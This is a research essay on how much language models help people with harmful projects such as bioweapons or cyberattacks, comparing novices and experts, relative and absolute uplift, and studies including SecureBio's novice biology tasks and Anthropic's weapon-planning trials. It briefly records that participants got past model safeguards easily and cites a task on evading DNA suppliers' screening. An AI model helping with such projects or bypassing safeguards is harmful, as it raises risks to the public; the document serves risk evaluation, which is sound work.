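# Whether the help a language model gives to harmful projects depends on the user's money, skills and access to materials

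## What uplift means and how a user's resources can change it

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence, uplift is the difference between what a user achieves with access to an AI model and what the same kind of user achieves without it. Most discussion of uplift concerns misuse. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks, can help a student through a chemistry course, and it might also help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network. But much of what such a person could learn from a model is already in libraries and on the internet. A model that states a dangerous fact gives no uplift to a user who would have found it in an afternoon of searching.

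Estimates of uplift now inform important decisions. Developers have named levels of model ability at which they will require stronger safeguards, and several of those levels depend on how much a model helps people with little training. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. They interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift studies, and they describe the method as promising but its limits as poorly understood.

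The same model can help some people much more than others. Someone with only a laptop and a doctoral student with access to a laboratory can ask the same question and read the same answer, but what each can do with it depends on the skills and resources they already have. People disagree about whether models add more to the abilities of badly equipped or well-equipped users, partly because they measure uplift in different ways.

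### Compared with what?

To measure uplift, researchers usually recruit a group of people, give a random half of them a model and set everyone the same task. The results of the half without the model provide an estimate of how the others would have done without it. Paskov and colleagues concede that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead uses "treatment effect", a statistical term that covers help, harm and no change. The same paper records how loosely organisations use "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used it for the gains of one model version over another, with no human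 in the comparison. The word "uplift" is still suitable if it can take a negative value, for cases where a model misleads users and they do worse than they would have without it.

The baseline is what the comparison group may use. In studies of misuse, it is usually the internet without language models. (Some researchers use "baseline" for a participant's score before the study began, and Paskov and colleagues reserve it for the reference point used to compare studies.) An internet without AI is getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results and that participants in the comparison group can use a chatbot at home. Both make the two groups more alike, so the study underestimates uplift. Updating the baseline as the technology improves can also hide uplift. If each study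 compares a new model with the previous year's tools, each will find only a small increase, and the larger total can go unnoticed. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues compared this to a frog in slowly heating water.

Uplift can be relative or absolute. If a given kind of user has a chance *p*₀ of succeeding without the model and *p*₁ with it, relative uplift is *p*₁ / *p*₀ and absolute uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. A model that raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 has a relative uplift of 5 and an absolute uplift of 0.004. A model that raises it from 10 per cent to 50 per cent also has a relative uplift of 5, but its absolute uplift is 0.4. Among a thousand users who try, the first model would add four successes and the second would add four hundred.

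Writers on misuse switch between relative and absolute measures of uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that people wrote with and without a model. They define uplift as a "relative increase" in capability over public tools, where "relative" only means "compared with". They use an absolute threshold to decide whether uplift is material. The gain must be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scale on which experts graded the plans, or ten percentage points if the scale is a probability. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, also uses percentage points, giving 15 as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find.

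### What a harmful project needs besides intent

Besides intent, a project to cause serious harm needs explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge, money, materials, organisation and time. Text does not affect all of these in the same way.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) defines explicit knowledge as what words, rules or other formal representations can express. Text supplies it directly. Even when a library holds every fact, a model has an advantage because the user no longer has to find and combine them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models on biology, says that somebody who searches for the pieces alone will probably fail to find them all (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, in the online AI publication Transformer).

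Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by practice or from colleagues. Examples include pipetting accurately and seeing why a routine experiment has failed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in 1966 as "we know more than we can tell", and scholars still disagree about why we cannot tell all we know. Harry Collins, who drew up a well-known taxonomy of tacit knowledge, holds that bodily skills such as riding a bicycle can be explained in principle, but that people cannot apply the rules fast enough. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this, arguing that no number of separate if-then rules can capture know-how in which all the variables shift together.

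How much a model can help depends partly on why tacit knowledge is hard to write down. If there is simply too much of it, a model with an enormous memory could store it and supply it piece by piece. Götting came to hold a similar view after a model beat most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. If the obstacle is the form of the knowledge, a model might still identify what has gone wrong in a particular case, but its user would get one diagnosis at a time and would not acquire the skill. Either way, text can help a user who is learning by practice but cannot replace the practice.

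Some tacit knowledge belongs to groups. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises Collins and Thorne's argument that scientists' judgement about which papers to take seriously forms in conversation within small, closed circles of experts, where current models cannot reach it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* reports that the prospects are better for individuals' know-how, because models can find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices. Brent and McKelvey (2025) take the strongest position in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments rely far too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that an untrained person can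 succeed using written sources, but not how many others tried and failed.

Developers have tried to test models for this kind of knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions that should be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure themselves or does not know people in the field. All the models in that comparison beat 63 per cent, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. Questions with written answers can only test know-how that somebody has managed to write down, so these scores need to be interpreted with some care.

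A language model cannot supply money or materials, but it can help a user obtain them by drafting a budget or explaining how a type of purchase works. Such help with procurement (obtaining the materials, equipment, premises and services that a project needs) may be very useful to someone who has never run a project, but the user still needs enough money and a willing seller.

Outsiders tend to overlook organisation. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, drew on studies of past weapons programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and concluded that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Intangible factors decided the outcome, and much of the difficulty lay in how scientists learn from one another. A model can draft a division of labour, but it cannot make colleagues competent or discreet. It can also save days of reading and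 perhaps weeks of failed attempts, though deliveries and month-long experiments still take as long as before.

Computer intrusion differs somewhat from other harmful projects because code is text, so a model that writes a program produces a working part of the tool. The user needs few materials beyond computers and network access. AI agents, which are models that operate software on their own, also carry out steps that the user would otherwise have to perform.

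### A worked example

Suppose a project needs only know-how and materials, and the chances of having enough of each are independent, so the chance of success is their product. The numbers here are invented. A novice, meaning a person with little or no training in the field, has a 0.10 chance of having enough know-how alone and a 0.50 chance with a model. An expert, meaning a person with advanced training or professional experience, has a 0.80 chance alone and a 0.90 chance with a model. The model does not change the chance of having enough materials, which is 0.80 for users with access and 0.05 for users without.

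| User | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without materials | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Novice with materials | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Expert with materials | 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 | 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The two novices have the same relative uplift, but the absolute uplift is sixteen times as large for the one with materials. If *k*₀ and *k*₁ are the chances for know-how without and with the model, and *m* is the chance for materials, then relative uplift is *k*₁*m* / *k*₀*m*, and *m* cancels. Absolute uplift is (*k*₁ − *k*₀) × *m*, which grows in proportion to *m*. A study that reports only a ratio therefore cannot show the difference that money and equipment make. The choice of measure can also settle a policy question. Gupta and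 colleagues count uplift as material only if it raises the probability of success by ten percentage points. Only the novice with materials meets that requirement, although the novice without materials also becomes five times as likely to succeed.

The model and materials also make each other more useful. A novice who starts with neither has a 0.005 chance of success. The model alone adds 0.02 and materials alone add 0.075, but the two together add 0.395, more than four times the sum of the separate gains. Controls on materials would therefore reduce how much the model helps.

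The expert's gain is small partly because relative uplift is a ratio, which leaves more room for improvement to people who start low. Someone who starts at 0.80 for know-how cannot have a relative uplift above 1.25 even with a perfect model, whereas the novice could reach 10. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists the extreme case, the ceiling effect, among the threats to a valid trial. Experts who already do a task almost perfectly cannot improve on it, so the absence of a gain reflects the task. A small uplift also does not mean a small danger, because the expert with a model still has the highest chance of success in the table.

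*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) uses the same multiplication to model production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result. The theory is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each additional uncertain requirement lowers the chance of success. If a project has six requirements, each with a 0.5 chance of being met, its chance of success is about 0.016, and making one requirement certain only doubles that.

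### Where the independence assumption fails

The example assumes that the chances multiply, that the model changes only know-how, and that the size of this change doesn't depend on the user's other resources. These assumptions can fail in real projects in at least three ways.

The model may also make materials easier to obtain. Suppose it raises the chance of obtaining them from 0.05 to 0.15 for the novice who has none. That novice's chance of success now goes from 0.005 to 0.075, a relative uplift of 15 and an absolute uplift of 0.07, while the novice who already had materials gains nothing extra. The badly equipped user's relative uplift is now three times the other's, though the absolute gain is still well below the other's 0.32. A trial that gives every participant a stocked bench cannot detect this effect. Gupta and colleagues had experts grade the acquisition of resources as a separate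 step, so such an effect could appear in their results. But every participant in a given scenario had the same fictional budget, $7,500 in three scenarios and $75,000 in the nuclear one, so their study cannot be used to measure how uplift varies with money. They also told graders to judge each step as though the earlier ones had succeeded, which treats the steps as separable, and then asked for an estimate for the whole plan.

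Know-how and materials can also go together simply because trained people tend to work where the equipment is. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a theoretical paper on workers who each perform two tasks, treats the correlation between a worker's skills as something that can affect an experiment's result. The correlation between know-how and materials similarly matters when estimating the chance of success. If half of a population are novices without materials and half are experts with them, multiplying the average chance for know-how by the average chance for materials gives about 0.19, but the true average chance of success without a model is 0.32.

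A more serious difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model's best work through good questions, checking and follow-up. METR notes that trials measure the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. In a laboratory trial with novices, 40 per cent never uploaded an image for the model to look at. A researcher at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used such tools would probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning about them. This skill is general, and anyone can practise it on harmless questions. Knowledge of the subject is harder to acquire, and it helps a user notice when an answer is wrong. In a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers with AI received false details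 about the laboratory equipment and became badly confused. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly holds that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to George Mason University (2024).

This can reverse the order of the users in the example. Suppose the know-how of the novice with materials rises only from 0.10 to 0.20, because they don't ask good questions, while the expert's rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Absolute uplift is then 0.08 for the novice and 0.12 for the expert. Relative uplift is still higher for the novice, at 2 compared with about 1.19.

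Finally, a project may have a bottleneck, a requirement that stops it however well the user meets the others. Suppose the chance of success equals the chance of meeting the hardest requirement, as it does when everyone who can meet that one can also meet the rest. Then the novice without materials has a 0.05 chance of success with or without the model, so the uplift is zero. The novice with materials goes from 0.10 to 0.50. The expert stays at 0.80 because access to materials limits the chance of success, and better know-how doesn't change that.

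*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies firms under a related assumption, that production is a sequence of steps none of which can make up for another. It finds that the gain from AI depends on how many steps AI can do and whether those steps are next to each other in the sequence. A firm pays people to do the steps that AI cannot, and a rich user with a harmful project could try the same. In practice, the bottleneck is often unknown. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to say whether a lack of knowledge is what holds people back.

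### Substitute or complement

One hypothesis is that the model substitutes for skill by giving novices what experts already have, so novices gain most and the gap between the two groups shrinks. A rival hypothesis is that the model complements skill and equipment, so the people who gain most are those who can already judge its answers and act on them.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), a theoretical economics paper, finds that AI tends to benefit the least knowledgeable people most when it works only as a co-pilot, but mainly benefits the most knowledgeable when it is autonomous. If this also held for misuse, the spread of autonomous agents would shift the advantage towards more capable users. That is very uncertain, because the paper models how firms organise work and pay for it, and does not include obstacles such as locked laboratories or suppliers who refuse an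 order.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the argument for complements in the case of misuse. It argues that experts will be able to use a model's new abilities before novices can, because they know what to ask and what a good answer looks like. The post's main concern is people with some training who are held up by a particular gap in knowledge, equipment or procedure. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* provides a little evidence for the opposite view. Novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. The largest gains might also go to people with intermediate skills, which is roughly what Gupta and colleagues assumed when they designed their study. They excluded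 well-trained people, who they thought would not need a model's guidance, and, in every domain except the nuclear one, people with no scientific training, who they thought could not act on it.

In the worked example, the model substitutes for skill but complements materials, which is why the novice with materials comes out ahead of the other two users. A test therefore has to vary skill and equipment separately. If the model substitutes for skill, then among users with the same equipment it should raise novices' success rate more than experts', and novices with a model should come close to experts without one. If it complements skill, the gap between novices and experts should widen, and novices should act on wrong answers that experts catch. Among users with the same skill, a model that makes up for missing equipment should help those in a bare room at least as much as those in a stocked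 laboratory. If it adds almost nothing in the bare room and a great deal in the laboratory, it complements equipment.

Such a test should measure absolute uplift, because ratios are biased towards showing larger gains for novices, and should use tasks on which unaided experts often fail. It also needs many participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that detecting a difference in effect between two groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. In one of its illustrations, a study large enough to find a moderate overall effect has a 10 per cent chance of finding that novices and experts respond differently. No trial, however large, can decide between the hypotheses if it recruits only novices and gives them all the same lab setup.

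## Who gains most from AI in ordinary work

Economists have measured how the benefits of AI vary with skill, using much larger samples than studies of misuse do. They studied ordinary workers and students, most of whom already had the tools and permission they needed. In most of these studies, AI helps weaker workers more, as we would expect if models substitute for skill. A trial with small businesses in Kenya found the opposite, and the reasons for the difference are relevant to misuse.

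### Customer support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 technical support agents who worked by chat for a large American software company. Most of them were in the Philippines. A chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. The company gave 1,636 of the agents an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mostly between autumn 2020 and the end of that winter. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies and links to internal documentation, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

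The company assigned access at random only in a pilot with about 50 workers. Otherwise, managers chose who attended a limited number of training sessions, and they tried not to take too many people off one team at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared changes in each agent's work after the assistant arrived with changes over the same months among agents without it. They estimate that the assistant raised problems solved per hour by 0.30, or 15 per cent. Managers could have biased this estimate by choosing people who were about to improve anyway, but the 22 pilot workers who received the assistant showed similar gains.

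The study ranked agents on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction before they had the assistant. With it, the lowest fifth solved about half a problem more per hour, a gain of 36 per cent. The top fifth solved no more per hour than before, and the share of problems they solved and their customer ratings fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Because the top fifth did not gain, the lowest fifth gained more whether uplift is measured in relative or absolute terms.

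The likely explanation is that the software firm that supplied the assistant had trained it on a large set of past conversations, labelled with their outcomes and with whether the agent was a top performer. The assistant could pass the best agents' habits on to everyone else, but the best agents had little to learn from their own methods. Less skilled agents did start to write more like skilled ones. They also seem to have learned something, since agents who had used the assistant still did better than before during outages, when it offered no suggestions. So a model can pass on some tacit knowledge, at least where somebody has recorded thousands of successes and failures at the same job.

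### Small businesses in Kenya

Running a business is a much more open-ended task. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, describes a randomised trial that Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs between May and November 2023. The researchers gave 322 entrepreneurs an assistant based on GPT-4 that answered business questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 received training guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. The businesses included farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Participants reported their revenues and profits in three surveys before the assistant became available and four afterwards.

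On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. The researchers then split the businesses at the median of their earlier performance. The weaker half did nearly 10 per cent worse with the assistant than without it, and the stronger half may have done more than 15 per cent better. The evidence for the loss is firmer. After correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, against the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the two halves also meets that threshold.

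Both halves asked similar questions and got similar advice, so Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice people chose to follow. Their appendix illustrates this with a made-up example in which cutting prices hurts a business and renting out new gaming accessories helps it. Owners gain from such a mix of advice if they can tell the good suggestions from the bad, but may lose otherwise. In customer support, by contrast, most suggestions were safe to follow. Otis and colleagues' explanation is plausible but not settled, and a February 2024 version of the paper instead pointed to weaker entrepreneurs asking for help with harder tasks.

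The trial also cannot separate skill from money, because it sorted people by how well their businesses were doing, which depends on money and location as well as judgement. Cutting prices needs no money up front, but buying new stock does, so some of the weaker entrepreneurs may have followed worse advice because it was all they could afford to follow. The result could therefore mean that the model helps more when users have better judgement, more money, or both.

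### Who has to check the answers

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, try to reconcile the two kinds of result with the idea of a "judgement burden", the expertise and effort people need to separate usable AI output from unusable output before they rely on it. The burden depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who has to check it. Skilled users should gain most if users must check the output themselves, but the help should reach weaker users too if somebody competent has already checked it.

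An experiment with 758 management consultants fits this account, because it tested the same workforce on different tasks. Dang and Nguyen note that GPT-4 narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker consultants on work it could do well. The economist Alex Imas reports in a running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that consultants who used it on a task beyond its abilities scored 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't. They had apparently trusted confident answers that were wrong.

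Dang and Nguyen's own evidence comes from a first-year economics course at a British university. For one half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts and study guides that a teaching assistant had checked. The share of marks below the boundary for an upper-second-class degree was 24.7 percentage points lower than the earlier year's results would predict, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. But no group of students received the same material unchecked. Dang and Nguyen concede that extra revision material might have helped the weakest students anyway. Students might also have moved revision time to the half of the course that had the extra material.

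It is also unclear what sort of skill good checking requires. Dang and Nguyen think it draws on knowledge of the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, however, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Skill at elicitation, including checking the model's answers, predicted who gained from the model, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse.

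### Results with newer models

The support desk used a model from before ChatGPT, and the Kenyan trial used one from 2023. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) describe a larger randomised experiment, run in late 2025 with GPT-4.1. The 1,174 participants, all adults in Argentina, had to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. An attached report contained all the information they needed. The researchers compared people who had completed at least half of a post-secondary degree with people who had completed less or had never started one.

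Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.83 in the more educated group, which cut the gap to 0.14. Less educated people with AI therefore did much better than more educated people without it, as we would expect if the model substitutes for skill. The remaining gap was partly due to more educated participants writing more detailed prompts and organising their work with the assistant better. The gap widened to 0.20 when the same people answered follow-up questions without AI.

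AI agents may narrow such gaps further while people have access to them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who wrote software with a chatbot and with a coding agent. Chatbot users with more coding ability completed the initial task more accurately, but ability made no detectable difference among agent users. Ability still predicted how well people understood the code they had produced, and most of the agents' advantage disappeared when people had to extend that code without them. A novice with an agent may therefore match an expert until a problem arises that the agent can't solve.

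Results outside experiments are less favourable to novices. Cruces and colleagues cite a study by Daniotti and others of more than 160,000 software developers, which found that the gains went mainly to experienced people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that people who know the subject of a task succeed more often with its coding agent and recover more easily from errors. In its March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) also found that long-standing users get successful answers more often. Neither of Anthropic's analyses includes a group working without Claude, so neither measures how much Claude helped.

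Better models could even reverse the pattern. In the theory in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, people either do a task themselves or delegate it to the technology, and inequality can fall and then rise as the technology improves. As an invented example, suppose output is design skill multiplied by bench skill. A designer with skills of 0.8 and 0.4 produces 0.32, and a technician with 0.3 and 0.9 produces 0.27. A tool that does design at 0.35 doesn't help the designer but raises the technician's output to 0.315, almost equal to the designer's. A tool that does design at 0.9 raises the designer's output to 0.36 and the technician's to 0.81. Once a tool is better than everyone at one part of a job, the person who is good at the other part benefits most.

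Weaker users therefore still gained more with a 2025 model, on a short task that came with all the necessary information. None of these newer experiments repeats the conditions of the Kenyan trial, in which people had to choose from advice of mixed quality and pay to act on it.

### How far the analogy goes

Even the least skilled fifth of support agents had been hired and trained for the job, and they were much closer in skill to the experts among them than a person with no scientific training is to a professional biologist. The agents also had three hours of instruction in the assistant, weekly meetings with a manager, and customers who would soon tell them if a fix had failed. Someone with a harmful project can't discuss it openly with colleagues, may find that the model refuses to answer, and might not learn for weeks that a step went wrong. That user has to do more of the checking, which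 makes the Kenyan trial the closer comparison, although its participants could buy what they needed legally.

Experiments also tend to give everyone the same task. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that junior and senior people in the same profession usually do different work, so a larger gain for juniors on a shared task may not hold in practice. Novices and experts who intend harm would probably attempt different projects too, and they may differ in whether they use AI at all. Imas finds in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that outside controlled studies, the people who take up AI often already have advantages such as a higher income.

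The most important difference is that these studies measure average output, which is what an employer cares about, while the danger from misuse comes from rare successes at very hard projects. The group with the larger average gain may not have the larger gain in successes. The averages from the Argentine experiment can illustrate this with two invented assumptions: scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a project succeeds only if the score is at least 4 standard deviations above the average for less educated people without AI.

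| Group | Average gain from AI | Successes per 100,000 without AI | Successes per 100,000 with AI | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 1.24 | 3 | 291 | 288 |
| More educated | 0.83 | 28 | 442 | 414 |

AI raises the less educated group's average score more and multiplies its number of successes by about 92, compared with 16 for the more educated group. But it adds more successes in the more educated group, because more of its members were already close to the required score. If the project were easy, requiring a score only 1 standard deviation above that average, the less educated group would gain more on every measure. A correct finding that novices gain most in routine work can therefore be a poor guide to who would gain most on a very difficult project.

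The illustration doesn't account for any effect of AI on how much results vary. If a model makes everyone's work more alike, it could raise the average but produce fewer exceptional results. Imas summarises a study of book publishing by Reimers and Waldfogel that offers some evidence on this. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of new books tripled and their average quality fell, largely because of new authors. The best thousand releases a month in each category were still better than those from before language models, but the best hundred were not.

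## Novices doing biology tasks on a computer

Some studies give untrained people biology problems relevant to weapons and measure how well they do with a model. These studies resemble misuse more closely than the research on ordinary work does, but they don't test laboratory skill because all the work takes place on a computer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. The novices had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. SecureBio ran the study with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models.

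The study had two groups. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people, who had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, worked on longer coding tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this second group to work with or without models.

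Participants worked on eight sets of tasks, with time limits from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a virology design exercise. People with models could use several of the best available in the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once Anthropic released it, Claude Opus 4. People without models could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries.

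### How much the models helped

Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The figure is an odds ratio: the ratio of right to wrong answers with a model, divided by the same ratio without one. The chance of a right answer rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a relative uplift of roughly 3.5 times and an absolute uplift of about 12 percentage points.

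Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, they scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for those without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent. On most of the task sets, scores with models also improved as people kept working, while scores without them barely changed.

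The ratios depend partly on how the tests are marked. In the virology test, each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and a person gets a mark only for choosing every true statement and no false ones. Suppose every question had five statements and people judged each one independently. Random guessing would then get 3.1 per cent of questions right, so novices without models did little better than chance. Their score corresponds to judging 55 per cent of statements correctly, and the score with models to 77 per cent. Relative uplift falls from 5.4 to 1.4 when measured by statements instead of whole questions. Strict marking is defensible because one mistake can ruin an experiment, but a ratio from such a test is hard to interpret without the underlying scores.

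### Did a scientific background matter?

The study can't show whether people with a scientific background gained more or less, because the two groups did different tasks. The groups also differed less than their labels suggest. Of the ten people in the supposedly non-scientific group, two had studied computing, one was studying neuroscience as part of a psychology degree, and one mentioned past laboratory work in notes on a multiple-choice task. Some people in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them.

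Results within the scientific group varied widely between tasks. On a coding task about DNA fragments, people scored 77.8 per cent with models and 16.7 per cent without. On a task about getting orders past DNA suppliers' checks, everyone scored zero with or without models. On the 13-hour virology exercise, people scored 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 15 people attempted each task, so these figures are imprecise.

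Zhang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the virology result. They gave every participant the published paper that the exercise was based on, so nobody had to search for it. If they are right, much of the help models gave elsewhere came from finding and combining the right sources. A user who already has the right paper, or knows a colleague who can name it, would gain much less. But the evidence is thin, because no group did the exercise without the paper and the researchers accidentally left a required instruction out of the version they gave to human participants.

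### The comparison with experts

Experts working without models had scores on four of the task sets, and novices with models beat them on three. On the virology test, the experts scored 22.2 per cent, 5.5 points below the novices with models. On the human pathogen test, they scored 31.0 per cent, about 10 points below the novices. The experts scored higher on a molecular biology test, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3.

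The conditions favoured the novices. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, while novices had up to 90 minutes. The extra time tended to help novices with models, but it can't explain the whole result, because novices without models had the same 90 minutes and still scored close to chance. In the virology test, at least, the experts answered questions within their own speciality, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

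It is also unclear who should count as an expert. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes the set of coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, defines experts as people with a doctorate in biology and at least two years of programming experience. These experts' scores varied widely, probably because they differed in motivation as well as in biology and coding ability. According to the paper, turning each task into a coding problem also suits models better than it suits biologists, who would normally approach some of these problems differently.

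The study's most important omission is a group of experts with models. Without one, it can't show whether models help novices more than they help experts. Novices with models did come close to experts without them, as we would expect if models substitute for skill.

### Models did better without the novices

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills in biology, the scores were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent. The researchers gave the models each question without worked examples. A person who chose a strong model, pasted in the question and copied out the answer would have beaten the average participant, who could spend up to an hour and a half on it.

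Part of the gap comes from the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues often compare novices with the best-performing model, but the novices divided their questions among several, and only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4. In the human pathogen test, novices with models scored almost exactly the same as the average model did alone.

The rest of the gap probably comes from what people did with the answers. In their notes, 83 per cent of people with models described checking what the models told them, and 52 per cent were unsure which of several models to believe. Somebody who can't judge the biology may check a correct answer and reject it. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices were also poor at judging when they were right. People with models scored only about 45 per cent on average on answers they were completely confident in.

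Neither of the two apparent exceptions is strong evidence that novices add something to a model's work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers stopped that part of the study early. In the long virology exercise, people with models beat the average model, but two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero.

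The hard part of using a model in these tests therefore seems to have been knowing when to accept its answer. Asking took very little skill, because participants could paste in each question as written. Someone running a project has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for a model to help, which may itself take training. Deferring to the model is also a better strategy in a test than in a laboratory, where a wrong answer may waste a month's work and materials that the user can't replace.

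The gap also means that the measured uplift is lower than these models could have provided. On the molecular biology test, a novice could have nearly doubled their score by copying the model's answers, which requires no knowledge of biology. If users learn to rely on models more, trained and untrained people could score almost the same on this sort of task, because many of their answers would be copied from the same source.

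Getting past a model's safeguards, another part of elicitation, seems to have required little skill. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of difficulty with safeguards in the notes of 89.6 per cent of participants who had models, though this figure includes everyone whose notes didn't mention safeguards.

### Anthropic's planning trials

In 2025, Anthropic ran trials on a task that was more like a real project. Participants had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on their key steps. Some participants had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude, in most cases with its safeguards removed.

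In the first trials, Anthropic compared outside recruits with its own employees, who presumably know how to get good work from a model. The recruits averaged 24 per cent without Claude and 50 per cent with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the employees averaged 27 and 57 per cent. The two groups used different versions of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025). The employees' gain was also only four points larger, and individual scores varied widely, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much skill at using a model matters.

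A later trial tested two newer models with outside participants, in groups of 8 to 10. Anthropic gives the results in the models' system card, the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes when it releases a model.

| Group | Average score | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 | 17 points |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

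Anthropic had decided that a relative uplift of 5 or more, or an absolute uplift of at least 80 percentage points, would mean significant additional risk, and that a relative uplift of 2.8 or less would be acceptable. The internet-only group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have given a relative uplift of 4 and an absolute uplift of 75 points, both below the levels for significant additional risk. Opus 4's relative uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

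The measured uplift also depends on how the graders mark the plans. Anthropic first put the relative uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2.1, but it was 1.53 under the updated marking scheme that Deloitte used for the later models.

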